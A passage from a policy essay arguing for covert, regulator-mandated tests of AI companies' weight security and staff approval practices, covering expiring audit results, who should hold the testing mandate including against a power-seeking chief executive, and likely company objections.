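Even so, the regulator would end up with a list of weaknesses at every leading AI company, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive material on the company's premises, where auditors would read it under controlled conditions. This helps, though it is less convenient. Gekker and colleagues argue that confidentiality should shape how an assessment takes place but should never prevent one, and they suggest security-cleared assessors and strict rules for handling data. Their position is right here, because a company could otherwise refuse any test by calling the system secret.

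### Results that expire

AI companies change their systems much faster than airports or nuclear plants do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions changes.

This rule greatly limits what the covert tests can show. If the company replaces its access software in July, catches from the first half of the year no longer show that the software works, and the six attempts left in each scenario support a catch rate of only 61%. If it makes such a change every month, there is about one attempt per scenario between changes, and a single catch supports a rate of only 5%. No realistic number of covert attempts could make up for changes that frequent.

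The regulator can avoid part of the problem by testing software and people separately. Engineers can have a program attempt a forbidden copy every hour and check that the software refuses. Gekker and colleagues propose continuous checks of roughly this kind. The regulator can then use covert attempts to test the staff, whose habits change more slowly than the software. An engineer who reported a suspicious request in March will probably still do so in September, even if the reporting button has moved.

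Technical changes can also affect how people behave. A new tool that sends approvers 500 requests a day instead of 20 will change their habits within a week. The company should therefore have to tell the regulator about changes to the approval process, and a large change should restart the count for people as well.

### When the executive is the person to fear

A bank's board knows about the simulated attack on the bank. That arrangement fails if the overseer is worried about the chief executive, as Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought are. An executive who has to approve the test can delay it, choose easy scenarios, warn the people involved or read the findings first. In a Lawfare interview, Brundage uses the term "Volkswagen problem" for the general difficulty of designing tests that a company can't fool (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026). Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised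 an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

In the illustration, the chief executive knows that tests happen and how often, but doesn't approve them or learn the dates, and so can't prepare for a particular test. The executive still has power over the staff, so it matters who holds the mandate.

| Who holds the mandate | Can they test without the chief executive's consent? | Main weakness |
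|---|---|---|
| The company's security team | No | Its head answers to the executive |
| Independent directors, or a trust like Anthropic's | Yes, if the company's charter gives them the power | They rely on executives for information and staff |
| A private auditor under contract | Only while the contract lasts | The company can end the contract |
| A government regulator | Yes, if a law says so | Officials might misuse the access or lose interest |

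Independent directors could start soonest, because a company can change its own charter without waiting for a law. They would need their own budget and the right to hire testers directly. But they usually know the executive well, and they may lose their seats in a dispute.

A private auditor is more independent of the company. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. According to Fortune (2026), it had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal, partly from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies. AVERI presents itself as a think tank and expects other firms to do most of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would pressure a company that cares about its reputation, but an executive planning to seize power would accept a bad audit report.

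Only a regulator with legal powers can require companies to accept surprise tests. But Davidson's list of suspects includes governments, and a head of state could use testing as a pretext for getting into a company's models. The illustration limits this risk by having private firms run the tests with empty systems and files of random numbers. A regulator can also cut back its own testing, as the American nuclear regulator is doing by handing mock attacks over to the plants. The best arrangement is probably a law that gives a regulator the power to require tests, with independent directors as its contacts inside each company. The regulator and the directors could then each raise the alarm if the other stopped doing its job.

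Even this arrangement can't fully test whether staff would refuse their chief executive, because the regulator would need someone with that authority to make the request. A senior manager could volunteer to ask a subordinate to skip an approval, which would give indirect evidence.

The tests might do more good by giving staff an excuse to refuse improper orders. Suppose employees expect one genuine improper order from a senior person every five years, and the testers give two fake ones a year. Then 10 out of 11 improper orders are tests, and an engineer can refuse any of them by saying he assumed it was a test. An executive who wanted the weights would have to convince him that the order was real, perhaps by giving it in front of witnesses. Covert tests wouldn't catch an executive who openly changed the rule, so the regulator should require notice of any change that exempts senior staff.

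An executive or thief caught trying to get access to a model could claim to have been testing the staff. Anyone who receives a suspicious request should therefore be able to ring the duty officer, who would confirm afterwards whether it was a test. The regulator should seal a record of each planned test beforehand, so that nobody can later make a false claim that an attempt was a test.

### What companies would say

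Companies are likely to object that the tests would damage trust among researchers who depend on quick favours from each other. But the volunteers only ask for things that the company's own rules already forbid or require somebody to check. With 36 requests a year spread among 60 approvers, each would see one about every 20 months, which seems a modest burden. The resentment would come from how companies treat employees who fail, so the law should forbid companies to punish an employee for a first failure.

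They might also complain that tests waste the security team's time and could hide a real attack. In the earlier example, the company's monitoring software raises 5,000 false alarms a year, so 48 tests would add about 1% to that number. A real attack could happen during a test, which is when the duty officer's quick answer matters most.

A stronger objection is that companies already test themselves. Anthropic has planned exercises with outside red teams, and these may be more skilful than anything a regulator would arrange. But airports scored better on tests run by their own staff than on the same type of test run by outsiders. A regulator could accept a company's own tests if it repeated a random sample of them and got about the same detection rate. This would be cheaper for everyone and would reward companies that test themselves honestly.

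Security teams may prefer to work openly with the testers. Gekker and colleagues think defenders learn more from joint exercises than from separate ones, because they can adapt immediately. That is probably true, but a joint exercise can't show whether anybody would have noticed the attack. The European banks do both, starting with a covert attack and then replaying it jointly, and AI companies could do the same every few months.

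Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each attempt takes two people a week, 48 attempts take about two person-years. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that their second level of audit would cost $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year.

Companies may care more about what a published miss would do to their reputation. If only willing companies took part, they would look worse than untested rivals. Reviews of published documents already have a version of this problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave Anthropic no credit for limiting access to its weights because its policy didn't specifically say that it did, so the score reflected the company's wording. A law that covers every leading developer from the same date would remove most of the disadvantage. The regulator should also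 fine companies only for late repairs and for tipping off the people under test, not for a miss. If a company fears a bad result more than the weakness itself, it has a reason to cheat, and the regulator would then learn nothing from the test.
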